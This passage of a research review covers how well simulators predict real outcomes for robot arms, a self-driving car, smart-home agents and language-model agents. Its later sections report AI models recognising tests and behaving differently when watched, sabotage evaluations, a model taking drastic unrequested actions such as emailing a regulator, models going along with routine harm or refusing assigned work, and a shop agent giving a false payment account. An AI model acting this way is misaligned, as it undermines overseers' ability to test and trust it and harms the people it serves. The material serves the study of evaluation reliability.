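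The team also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. An image-editing model changed the picture from the overhead camera, and a version of Veo generated the other three views to match. The edits added a coloured cloth or a small or large soft toy, or gave the robot an unfamiliar object to pick up. The team then recreated the edited scenes on a real table as closely as it could. The study used more than 1,600 real trials in total, including those in the recreated scenes.

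For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that the soft toys would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. The real trials matched these predictions, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86 across the types of change. The videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, the policy reached for a familiar banana instead.

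The team also compared five of the policies in the altered scenes. Simulated and real success rates were again correlated, especially for the new backgrounds and the toys. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them for the simulator to detect.

Finally, the team searched for unsafe behaviour. It generated hazardous scenes and kept those where judging the danger required both the instruction and the picture. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was close to the block. The simulated gripper touched the hand. In another, the simulated robot closed a laptop with scissors still inside. When the team set up these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

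A simulator doesn't have to be well calibrated to be useful for this kind of search, since a few careful real trials can confirm each suspected problem. But those trials don't show how many problems the simulator missed.

The video model also made visible mistakes. In one example, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The model had particular difficulty simulating contact with small objects. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, so the results provide little evidence about long tasks such as clearing a whole table. The team describes consistent video over a minute or more as a goal for future work.

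### Longer rollouts and automatic judges

*RoboWorld* extended closed-loop tests to 30 seconds. It compared eight policies' scores in simulation with their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on trials with real robots. The simulated runs started from pictures of those trials, and GPT-4o scored the resulting 4,186 videos. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.989. The comparison took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

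The correlation between the simulated and real rankings was 0.970 when GPT-4o gave policies 0 to 5 points for progress, and 0.922 when only success or failure counted. Points give a policy credit for progress it made before a fault in the simulation. If a policy picks up the right object and the object then vanishes, success-or-failure scoring counts this as the policy's failure. With eight policies, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking gives a correlation of 0.976, so the difference between the scoring methods is equivalent to about two such swaps.

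The team then edited the starting pictures to show places such as a spacecraft interior, a mine tunnel and an operating room. The simulated scores in these places correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. The team takes this as a sign that developers could use the method to test robots for such places, but that doesn't follow, because no robot was tested in a real one. The result may only mean that policies which do well in ordinary rooms also do well in the simulator's version of a spacecraft. It also suggests that a simulator can rank policies correctly even when it depicts their surroundings inaccurately.

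Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, report a similar correlation, 0.983, for a video model called HF-WM. They compared six policies from RoboArena in 90 sessions each, or 540 evaluations, and GPT-5 judged whether each video showed a success. The MMRV was 0.002, so any policies the simulator misranked had almost the same real success rate.

This test was easier than RoboWorld's because it was not a closed loop: HF-WM received the first picture and the session's recorded actions in order, and the policy never reacted to the generated frames. Recorded actions can also contain clues about what happened. If an arm goes back down after closing its gripper, for example, the first grasp probably failed. The result shows that the model can infer the outcome of known actions, which is useful, but a developer testing a new policy has no recorded actions to give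 it.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* tested policies in a closed loop on tasks that included threading a rope and sweeping piles of small objects. The simulator can generate stable video for more than ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The policies' simulated scores correlated strongly with their real ones.

Video simulators can err in either direction. Success rates in Veo's simulations were too low, while Ctrl-World, the video model that Bardhan and colleagues improved, made tasks look easier than they were. Developers therefore have to measure each simulator's error instead of applying one standard correction to all of them.

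One likely reason for high scores is that most robot recordings show successes. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) write that a model trained on such recordings may show an object rising with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. To correct this, they altered recorded movements so that some would fail, had their model generate videos of the results, and trained it to avoid faults that people had marked in earlier videos. In a test with 160 altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

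No robot carried out those altered movements. Human judges only checked whether the videos looked physically possible, so the test doesn't show that the predicted outcomes were right. For example, a video may look plausible whether a can slips from the gripper or stays in it.

*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between success rates in its video model and in LIBERO, a physics simulator. This shows that a video model can reproduce another simulator's results, but it is again not a comparison with reality. If LIBERO has a wrong friction coefficient, a model that matches it perfectly will have the same error.

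Picture quality is also a poor substitute for real trials. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven video models using recordings of eight real tasks. People scored the generated episodes from 0 to 3, giving 2 points to a flawed video with the right outcome and only 1 to a clean video with the wrong outcome. The study sampled 324,000 video segments, or roughly 11,000 to 16,000 full episodes at about 20 to 30 segments each. It concludes that following the robot's actions accurately over a long rollout matters more than short-term visual realism. A developer who chose a simulator from a few seconds of video could easily pick the wrong one.

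### How much a high correlation proves

A correlation from six or eight policies is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n policies. For HF-WM, r is 0.983 and n is 6, so z is 2.38 with a standard error of 0.58. The interval for z runs from 1.25 to 3.51, which corresponds to correlations from 0.85 to almost 1. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives:

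| Comparison | Policies | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues, success with contest settings | 9 | 0.18 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Kadian and colleagues, success with best settings | 9 | 0.84 | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| SIMPLER, Coke can | 6 | 0.976 | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| HF-WM | 6 | 0.983 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

RoboWorld's result is strong even at the lower end of its interval. The Veo study's correlation of 0.86 across types of change is much weaker evidence because it is based on only four types. Its interval runs from −0.58 to 1.00, and still includes zero if the unchanged scenes are counted as a fifth type.

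These intervals assume that the policies are a random sample from some larger population, which is never quite true. Researchers choose which policies to compare, and a mix of very good and very bad ones makes a high correlation easy to get. Suppose six policies have these success rates:

| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 10% |
| C | 15% | 5% |
| D | 80% | 90% |
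| E | 85% | 85% |
| F | 90% | 80% |

The correlation is 0.98, about the same as HF-WM's, but the simulator reverses the real order within the three bad policies and within the three good ones. A developer who used it to choose among D, E and F would pick the worst of them. The MMRV of 0.08 is at least a slight sign of the problem.

One of SIMPLER's six policies was saved at the very start of its training, when it could do almost nothing. Any reasonable simulator should rank it near the bottom, but developers more often want to know whether this week's version is slightly better than last week's. To show that a simulator can detect such small differences, researchers would need to compare policies of similar strength, with enough real trials to establish which is better.

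Simulated success rates can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be far too high or too low, as with the simulator that halved every success rate. A developer could still use such a simulator to choose a policy, but a factory could not use it to estimate daily failures.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A few real trials can correct a simulator's estimate of a policy's average performance when it is too high or too low. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a random selection of them on the real robot. They measure how far off the simulator was, on average, in the repeated scenes and adjust the average score from all the simulated scenes by that amount. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

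Let n be the number of scenes with both a real score Y and a simulated score f, and let N be the number of additional scenes with only a simulated score. The estimate of the policy's real average is

(average of f over all n + N scenes) + (average of Y − f over the n paired scenes)

If the simulator scores every scene 0.3 too high, for example, each difference Y − f is 0.3 too low, and the errors cancel exactly. Even if the errors vary between scenes, the estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is, as long as the paired scenes are a random sample of all the scenes.

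In one experiment, the policy had only learned to put a toy tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each attempt earned between 0 and 1 point, with partial credit for a good grasp. In 60 paired scenes, the average real score was 0.246 and the average simulated score was 0.188, so the simulated score was too low by 0.058. Adding that difference to 0.175, the average over all 760 simulated scenes, gives a corrected estimate of about 0.23 for the real score.

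The 60 real trials by themselves already give an unbiased estimate of 0.246. The simulated trials can only make the estimate more precise, and they do so only if the differences Y − f vary less than the real scores Y. The variance of the differences is

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is their correlation. This is smaller than Var(Y) only if ρ is greater than σ_f/(2σ_Y). If the two kinds of score vary equally, the correlation has to be above 0.5.

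This is a correlation across scenes for a single policy. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still be poor at predicting which scenes a given policy will fail in. Badithela and colleagues tried to raise the correlation across scenes by using the same random seed for the policy in the simulated and real runs. They also averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real starting position, because a tiny shift of the object can change the real result.

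They also tested π₀, a general-purpose policy, with objects in four starting positions and then in only the three easier ones:

| | Tomato policy | π₀, four positions | π₀, three easier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across scenes | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score, same scenes | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
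| Variance of the differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

For the tomato policy, the simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. This is equivalent to saving over a quarter of the real trials the team would have needed to get an interval that narrow without simulation.

With the three easier positions, the average simulated score was only about five points too low, but the simulated scores did not help at all, and including them would have doubled the variance. π₀ almost never failed at these positions, and the few real failures did not happen in the scenes where it failed in simulation. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, where developers want to measure rare failures of a policy that usually works.

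In the test with four positions, the benefit of adding simulated scenes had levelled off after about 500. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from differences between the real and simulated results in the 60 paired scenes, and only more real trials or a more accurate simulator can reduce it.

The choice of scenes can also introduce an error that the correction doesn't remove. The additional scenes used objects from a library of 3D models, because the team had only about 120 real objects. In the test with four positions, π₀ scored 0.820 in simulation with copies of the real objects but 0.772 with the library's objects. The formula gives an estimate of about 0.78, against 0.825 from the real trials. Most of that difference comes from the harder objects in the library, so 0.78 would be the better estimate only if the robot's future work resembles the library more than the toy kitchen.

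## When a pass in simulation fails in reality

A simulator that ranks policies correctly helps a developer choose between them. Before using the chosen policy, the developer also needs to know how often it will cause damage, and whether it will succeed in reality at a task it passed in simulation. Researchers have checked this with robot arms, a self-driving car and the lights in a house.

### Correct rankings and wrong violation rates

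*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave household robot tasks a safety rule separate from the goal. For example, a robot has to take an object out of a crowd of tableware without toppling or dropping anything. In the simulator, a program checks the rule at every step. Each fine-tuned policy broke the rule in 6% to 21% of its successful simulated runs.

The team then compared the simulator with a real Franka arm. Three policies (π₀.₅, π₀ and GR00T N1.6) did the tableware task and a drawer task, in which the arm had to move an object out of the way and open a drawer. Each policy did each task in its original scene and in changed scenes, where the target object had a new colour or the objects were in different places. Each of the twelve combinations of policy, task and scene type had 30 simulated and 30 real runs.

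A safe success is a run that reaches the goal without a violation. By this measure, simulation put the three policies in the same order as reality for both tasks, in the original and the changed scenes. Across the twelve combinations, simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.88 for safe success and 0.91 for task success. For violations, the correlation was only 0.09. These are the counts for the changed scenes, out of 30 runs:

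| Task and policy | Safe successes, simulated | Safe successes, real | Violations, simulated | Violations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, π₀.₅ | 18 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| Tableware, π₀ | 15 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Tableware, GR00T N1.6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Drawer, π₀.₅ | 7 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Drawer, π₀ | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.6 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

The ranking can be right while the violation rates are wrong because the ranking depends on the number of safe successes, not on how the other runs go wrong. In the changed tableware scenes, π₀.₅ fell short of a safe success in 12 simulated runs, all of them harmless failures. On the real arm, it fell short in 17 runs, and all 17 were violations, including 14 in which it reached the goal. The more skilful policies still completed more tasks safely, so the ranking stayed the same even though none of the damage had appeared in simulation.

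More simulated runs would probably not have revealed the problem. The changed tableware scenes produced no violations in 90 simulated runs, so the simulated rate is very likely below about 3%, whereas the real rate was 59% (53 out of 90). In the main benchmark, which the team ran only in simulation, seven policies made 5,775 attempts at tableware tasks without a single violation, although some of them hardly ever succeeded. This suspicious result may mean that the simulated tableware is too stable or that the rule is too lenient, since it counts an object as toppled only if it tilts by more than 45 degrees.

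Part of the difference may come from how the runs were compared. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and an operator judged the real runs by eye, so the operator may have counted knocks that the program would have ignored. With twelve points, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.09 runs from −0.51 to 0.63, so a moderate relationship is possible. The ranking result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers the same three policies in the same order each time.

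A low violation rate can be misleading, because a policy that hardly touches anything breaks very little. In the changed drawer scenes, GR00T had the most violations in simulation and the fewest in reality, but 25 of its 30 real runs were harmless failures. In the simulated benchmark, the policies without fine-tuning appeared to be about 80% safe, but at least half of that figure came from runs in which the arm never touched a relevant object.

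The kinds of accident did carry over from simulation to the real arm. In both, GR00T sometimes knocked the object over before opening the drawer. As with the search for hazards in the Veo simulator, simulation helped find what can go wrong but gave no usable estimate of how often it would.

This matters for proposals on when to accept a simulator's results. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for learned world models:

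- At level 0, the generated world looks plausible.
- At level 1, it responds differently to different actions.
- At level 2, its developers state the conditions and the horizon for which it is valid, and it rejects anything outside them.
- At level 3, they can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the policy.
- At level 4, they have measured a correlation between simulated and real outcomes under the stated conditions.

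Peng and colleagues' results suggest that developers should measure the correlation for level 4 separately for each question. Otherwise, a simulator could qualify on its success rates even if its violation rates were useless.

### Near misses on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares individual simulated cases with real ones. In the scenario, a self-driving car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. Three numbers define each case: how long the pedestrian waits before starting, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The team built the simulator from laser scans and photographs of a test track in California.

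The team simulated 1,294 randomly drawn cases. They counted a case as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which is close to a collision because the front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre. Only 2% of the cases were unsafe. They then chose seven cases to test on the track: two unsafe cases, two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones, and three "marginal" cases, which were safe but had unsafe ones nearby.

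On the track, a Lincoln sedan with the open-source driving software Apollo met a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. The 23 runs came out as follows:

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation (2 cases, 8 runs) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation (5 cases, 15 runs) | 1 | 14 |

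In reality, 62.5% of the runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of the runs of cases that were safe in simulation were safe. The search was good at finding dangerous situations, since both unsafe cases led to at least two unsafe runs on the track. The one unsafe run among the 15 runs of safe cases gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate of false clearances (passes that turn out to be failures in reality). The 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 32%, even if one treats repeated runs of the same case as independent. The team also picked the cases deliberately, so the estimate doesn't apply to all the cases that were safe in simulation.

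The false clearance came from a marginal case. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation, but came within 1.94 metres in the first real run. In the next two real runs, the distances were 6.36 and 5.73 metres. The risk was not apparent from the simulated distance, which was larger than the 5.45 metres in one of the two cases that the team considered clearly safe. However, slightly different timing led to unsafe runs in simulation, so a developer who wants to clear a particular case should simulate similar cases as well.

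Some of the variation came from the equipment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so somebody had to trigger it at the end of a countdown. To separate this from errors in the simulator, the team took the actual timings from four of the runs and simulated each run five more times. The simulated paths were much closer to each other than to the real path. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model driving slightly uphill. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

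They also replayed the track recordings to find out why the car had behaved unsafely. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, including the false clearance, it kept switching between giving way and driving on.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of this field, recommends that researchers report the full table of passes and failures, as above, and separate routine cases from those near the limit, because routine cases can otherwise hide the errors. For example, in a random sample of Fremont and colleagues' cases, a simulator that passed every case would agree with their simulator 98% of the time.

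### Four ways to check whether a light is off

In these track tests, everyone could agree on what counted as a failure. For a software agent that controls devices, whether a run counts as a failure can depend on when and where the tester looks. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a task as simple as switching a light on or off.

Zhan and colleagues used SimuHome, a simulator that Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built to test language models that control household devices. It updates the simulated home every tenth of a second. For most device-control tasks, it judges success by the final state of the simulated devices. Zhan and colleagues also ran the same commands in a real home that used the open-source software Home Assistant, with a camera pointed at the lights.

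Before each session, the team checked that the camera could tell whether the light was on or off by comparing the brightness of the picture in each state. The difference had to be at least 20 times the usual variation between frames, and above a fixed minimum. The team threw out two early sessions, one at dusk and one at midday, because the camera could not distinguish the two states well enough. If the camera evidence for a trial was missing or unreliable, the team counted the trial as undecided, not as agreement.

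SimuHome passed all 240 light trials. In the real home, the team asked four questions about each trial:

| Question | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| Completion: has the state already changed when the command reports that it is done? | 240 |
| Reported state: does the software show the right state after a set delay? | 20 |
| Observable effect: does the camera see the right state after a set delay? | 42 |
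| Settled outcome: is the light in the right state once it has had time to settle? | 0 |

The false clearance rate was therefore 100%, 8.3%, 17.5% or 0%, depending on the question. In all 42 failures on the observable effect, a light was still on when it should have been off, at delays of a quarter of a second or less. In a pilot test with a single light, the team checked a tenth of a second after the command to turn it off. The camera showed the light still on in all five trials, although the software usually reported it as off. The 20 failures on reported state occurred at the shortest delay, a twentieth of a second.

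A real command has to travel through the software to the lamp, and the lamp takes a moment to go dark. The software may record the new state before or after the lamp goes dark. If the simulator changes the state at once, a check gets the same answer after any delay, so the simulation doesn't reproduce these timing differences.

Checking the result too early can also make an agent look worse than it is. In Seo and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 often told lights to fade to a new brightness over two or three seconds, but the simulator checked them immediately. When the team waited three seconds before checking, GPT-4.1's success rate on that type of task rose from 44% to 62%.

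The right check depends on what people want to know, as Sargent's principle implies. Someone who wants a dark bedroom cares only about the final outcome. But an agent that bases its next action on the state reported right after a command needs that report to be correct at that moment. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a heater on a smart plug, where the reported state may be the only evidence that the heater is off.

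A quarter-second delay would rarely matter for a heater, but the team also found a much longer delay. After somebody switched on a television by other means, the software kept showing the old state for at least about 160 seconds in the two clearest cases. In another test, a door sensor opened and closed 20 times, which should have produced about 40 changes, but the software recorded 85.

The light trials used fixed commands, but the pattern was similar when the team tested a live agent that plans its actions with a language model. Of the 32 trials that SimuHome passed, 12 failed on the observable effect, four on reported state and none on the settled outcome. Such comparisons only work if the agent does what the test scenario specifies. In simulation, an existing agent program, Hermes, always did, but two programs that the team wrote did in only 52% to 88% of trials. When the team switched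 one of these to another language model and its serving software, the share rose to 100%.

### Predicting which passes will fail

Since the simulator passed every light trial, its verdicts could not show which passes were unreliable. Zhan and colleagues therefore tried to predict this from earlier measurements. They sorted the measured passes into classes by the question asked, whether the device was switching on or off, and the route that the command took. If k out of n passes in a class had failed in reality, the predicted risk for that class was

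(k + ½) / (n + 1)

With three failures in ten, for example, the risk is 3.5/11, or about 32%. With no failures in ten it is about 5%, so a short record without failures never gives a risk of zero.

The team froze this risk profile, then tested it on a route they had never measured on real devices, in which a door sensor switches a lamp. The passes came from the real home software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome, so the test shows whether a pass in the software holds for a physical lamp. The team first ran three sessions with 36 trials, and later eight sessions with 96 trials in a single day, using curtains to control the light.

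They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a failure and 0 for a pass). Lower is better:

| Prediction method | First three sessions | Later eight sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Failure rates by route and delay only | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup table of each device's delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |
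| Frozen risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The profile beat the route-only baseline in all eleven sessions. But six of the later eight sessions had the same outcomes in all 12 trials, so they were closer to one session repeated than to independent tests. The probability of winning all eight by chance would be 1 in 256 only if each session were a separate coin toss. The route-only baseline was also easy to beat, because it ignores which question the tester is asking, and the settled outcome never failed.

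The lookup table, which records how long each device took to switch on or off in earlier trials, is a harder test. It beat the profile in seven of the eight later sessions. The profile scored better in the first three sessions, when daylight was changing, but the difference could be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a lookup table works best when conditions stay the same and that a profile may cope better when they change. That is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. Timing each device seems to be the better method for a home whose devices behave consistently.

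The prediction result comes from one home, and the physical trials covered little more than lights, switches and simple sensors. The team repeated the basic comparison in an office, with 120 trials, and in a second home, with 80. They found no false clearances on completion, reported state or the settled outcome at either site. The software there records a new state only when the device confirms it, so the reported state could not change before the device did. The team also measured a different kind of connection in the second home, which reported the new state 50 to 500 milliseconds too early. The cameras at these sites could not time changes of less than a second, so the trials could not measure the observable effect at short delays.

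These results make it hard to give a general false clearance rate, even for something as simple as a lamp. The rate depends on how a home's software reports a change, so a developer has to measure it in each home.

### When a second simulator adds no check

A cheaper safeguard would be to run each test in a second simulator and accept a pass only if the test passes in both. How much this helps depends on whether the simulators make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly passes 20% of the plans that would fail in reality. Both would pass only 4% of those plans if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they make the same mistakes.

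Zhan and colleagues tried this with *S5-HES Agent* (2026), another smart-home simulator. They compared its verdicts and SimuHome's with stored results from 160 of the real light trials. The verdicts matched in every trial where both simulators produced one. Requiring both to pass lowered the false clearance rate for the observable effect from 30 out of 160 (18.75%) to 21 out of 120 (17.5%). The rate fell because a quarter of the trials dropped out, not because the second check caught any failures. S5-HES works in steps of a tenth of a second and could not produce a verdict at the shortest delay.

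An earlier study, *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023), had a better result. It tested lane-keeping software in two driving simulators with different physics engines. In four of six comparisons, the combined result predicted failures better than either simulator alone. For one driving model, for example, the steering errors were too small in one simulator and too large in the other, so the combined result was closer to the truth.

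The stand-in for reality in that study was a third simulator, a digital copy of a small model car, so any error that all three shared would have gone unnoticed. The team also counted a failure only if both of the other two simulators showed one. That reduces false alarms, but avoiding false clearances would require stopping a plan if either simulator showed a failure.

*SimFusion* (2026) also compared two driving simulators, one more detailed than the other. They agreed mostly on scenarios where nothing went wrong and disagreed mainly on dangerous ones. Only 1.7% of scenarios produced a failure in both. The method therefore uses the detailed simulator only for scenarios where the extra detail is expected to change the result. Developers could choose cases for real tests this way, but it would not have helped with the lights, because the two smart-home simulators agreed on every trial that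 both could evaluate.

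## Staged software environments for language model agents

Agents that write code, answer email or make payments can do damage, so developers first test them in staged software environments. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup for agents that type commands into a terminal. The agent gets a written instruction and works in a container, a sandbox with its own programs and files. A script then checks the result. If the task was to repair a program, for example, the script might run it and compare its output with the correct output.

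The commands run on real software, but a solution can also depend on conditions that the instruction never mentions, such as permission to write to a certain folder. The team had GPT-5.5 find such conditions in tasks it had solved and change one of them. They kept a changed task only if the old solution now failed and GPT-5.5 still found a new one at least once. Success rates fell on all three sets of tasks:

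| Task set | Seven models on average, original tasks | Seven models, changed tasks | GPT-5.5, original tasks | GPT-5.5, changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1% | 53.4% | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| TB-Lite | 63.6% | 37.6% | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 88.8% | 79.7% |

The agents often saw signs of the change, but the weaker ones tended to repeat an approach that no longer worked. Telling them what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss. These figures don't predict losses in real use, because the team looked for changes that would break a known solution. They probably also overstate GPT-5.5's performance, because the team kept only changed tasks that it had solved.

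### Imitated tools

When a copy of the real software isn't available, a language model can imitate the tools. Yangjun Ruan, Honghua Dong and colleagues took this approach in ToolEmu, which they presented in 2024. A second language model reads the whole run and judges whether the agent did something harmful. The team tested agents on 144 tasks with 36 sets of tools, and even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases.

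Human raters judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified could really happen. The rest were false alarms, some because the imitated tool did something the real one would not.

ToolEmu's estimate of how many failures are realistic covers only failures found in simulation. Suppose an agent fails 30 of 100 simulated tasks. At ToolEmu's rate, about 21 of those failures are realistic, but the number of passes that would fail with the real software could be zero or 20. An agent might pass because the simulated file system asks for confirmation before deleting anything, while the real one deletes at once. To estimate how often this happens, developers would have to rerun a random sample of the passes with the real software in a sandbox.

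### Tests that a model can recognize

In newer tests, a language model also invents the scenario during the test. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, gives an "auditor" model a short brief, such as finding out whether the model under test will hide a mistake. The auditor writes the tested model's instructions, plays the user and invents the result of every tool call. A judge model scores the transcript. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try something else. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the auditor sometimes did this after the tested model had noticed an error in the simulation.

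Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, distinguish two suspicions that a tested model may have. If the model thinks the people and services around it are simulated, it may do things it would avoid in reality, and the test overestimates its misconduct. If it thinks somebody is testing its alignment (whether it acts as intended), it may behave better than it otherwise would, and the test underestimates its misconduct.

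Petri 2.0 introduced a realism filter, which scores each of the auditor's actions and returns it for revision if the score is too low. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use much more computation on each action in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. In their main version, the auditor drafts four candidates. For each one, a copy of the tested model identifies what makes it look like a test, and the auditor revises it. After two rounds of this, the copy picks the candidate that looks most like real use.

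To measure realism, the team shows a copy of the tested model a staged transcript and a real one, and asks which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the copy chooses the staged transcript. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

| Tested model | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With repeated criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
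| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

For coding tasks, the team also ran the model inside the program it would use at work, such as Claude Code, and intercepted its messages. The instructions and tool definitions were real, and only the replies were invented. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%. GPT-5.5's rose from 0.1% to 3%, and to 9% when the team combined both techniques. The realism filter alone left GPT-5.5's win rate at 1% or less.

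Despite these improvements, Opus 4.8 picked out the real transcript 93% of the time in the main experiment. There are clues besides the topic of the test. The team also started simulations from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions, so that the task was ordinary. Neither technique alone brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

The win rate probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Counting only the transcripts in which a model mentions a test probably understates the problem. The gains in the table may also be somewhat inflated, because copies of the same model chose the candidates and judged the finished transcripts. When a planner uses a simulator to pick a plan, the winning plan's score is inflated for a similar reason. Still, the aim is to convince this particular model, so its judgment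 is the relevant one.

### Two readings of a near-zero result

David Lindner, Victoria Krakovna and Sebastian Farquhar tested Google's Gemini agents for sabotage with Gram, an auditing tool similar to Petri. According to a summary by Ahlqvist and colleagues, more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage close to zero.

The earlier sabotage may have been an artefact of the test design. An agent instructed to pursue its goal at any cost, and given an obvious opportunity to cheat, may assume it is supposed to cheat. Alternatively, the agents may still be willing to sabotage under conditions that the new tests no longer create.

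Ahlqvist and colleagues found more concerning behaviour in realistic tests than in ordinary ones for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but less for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's failures in the ordinary tests were largely drastic actions that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. They occurred when the model had found evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could reach no human. The realistic tests never combined these conditions, so GPT-5.5's better score doesn't show how it would act under them. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary tests, but in the realistic ones it went along with harm that was part of routine work.

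Realism therefore changes what the test measures as well as removing false alarms. Developers could separate the two explanations by varying realism and temptation one at a time. They could also train a model to commit sabotage and check whether the new test catches it. If it doesn't, a score near zero means little. The number of runs matters too, since no sabotage in 300 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1%.

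In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage. However, two of the models often refused to take part in some of the work, which left them no chance to sabotage it.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Researchers can also look for what a staged environment leaves out by giving an agent a similar job in the real world. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has done this with a small shop. In the company's simulation, Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, while a formula calculates sales from factors such as price, day of the week and weather. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended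 with about $2,200 in cash and stock on average, compared with $844 for a human who tried it once. Results varied widely between runs, and some agents never recovered after misreading a delivery date.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It lost money, mostly for reasons that were absent from the simulation, where a formula determined purchases and customers couldn't haggle. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. After they requested tungsten cubes, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them below cost. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

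Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools for tracking costs and customers had also almost eliminated loss-making weeks at the real shop. But the agent was still easy to mislead. It was willing to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which is illegal in the US. When the Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away most of its stock.

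Nobody ran the same model with the same tools in both settings, so these results don't measure the reality gap in dollars. They do show that customers who try to trick the agent were an important omission from the first simulation. Anthropic's employees and the reporters were probably more eager to try this than ordinary shoppers, so the real trials may have been harder than running a normal shop.

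### A test that reached real people

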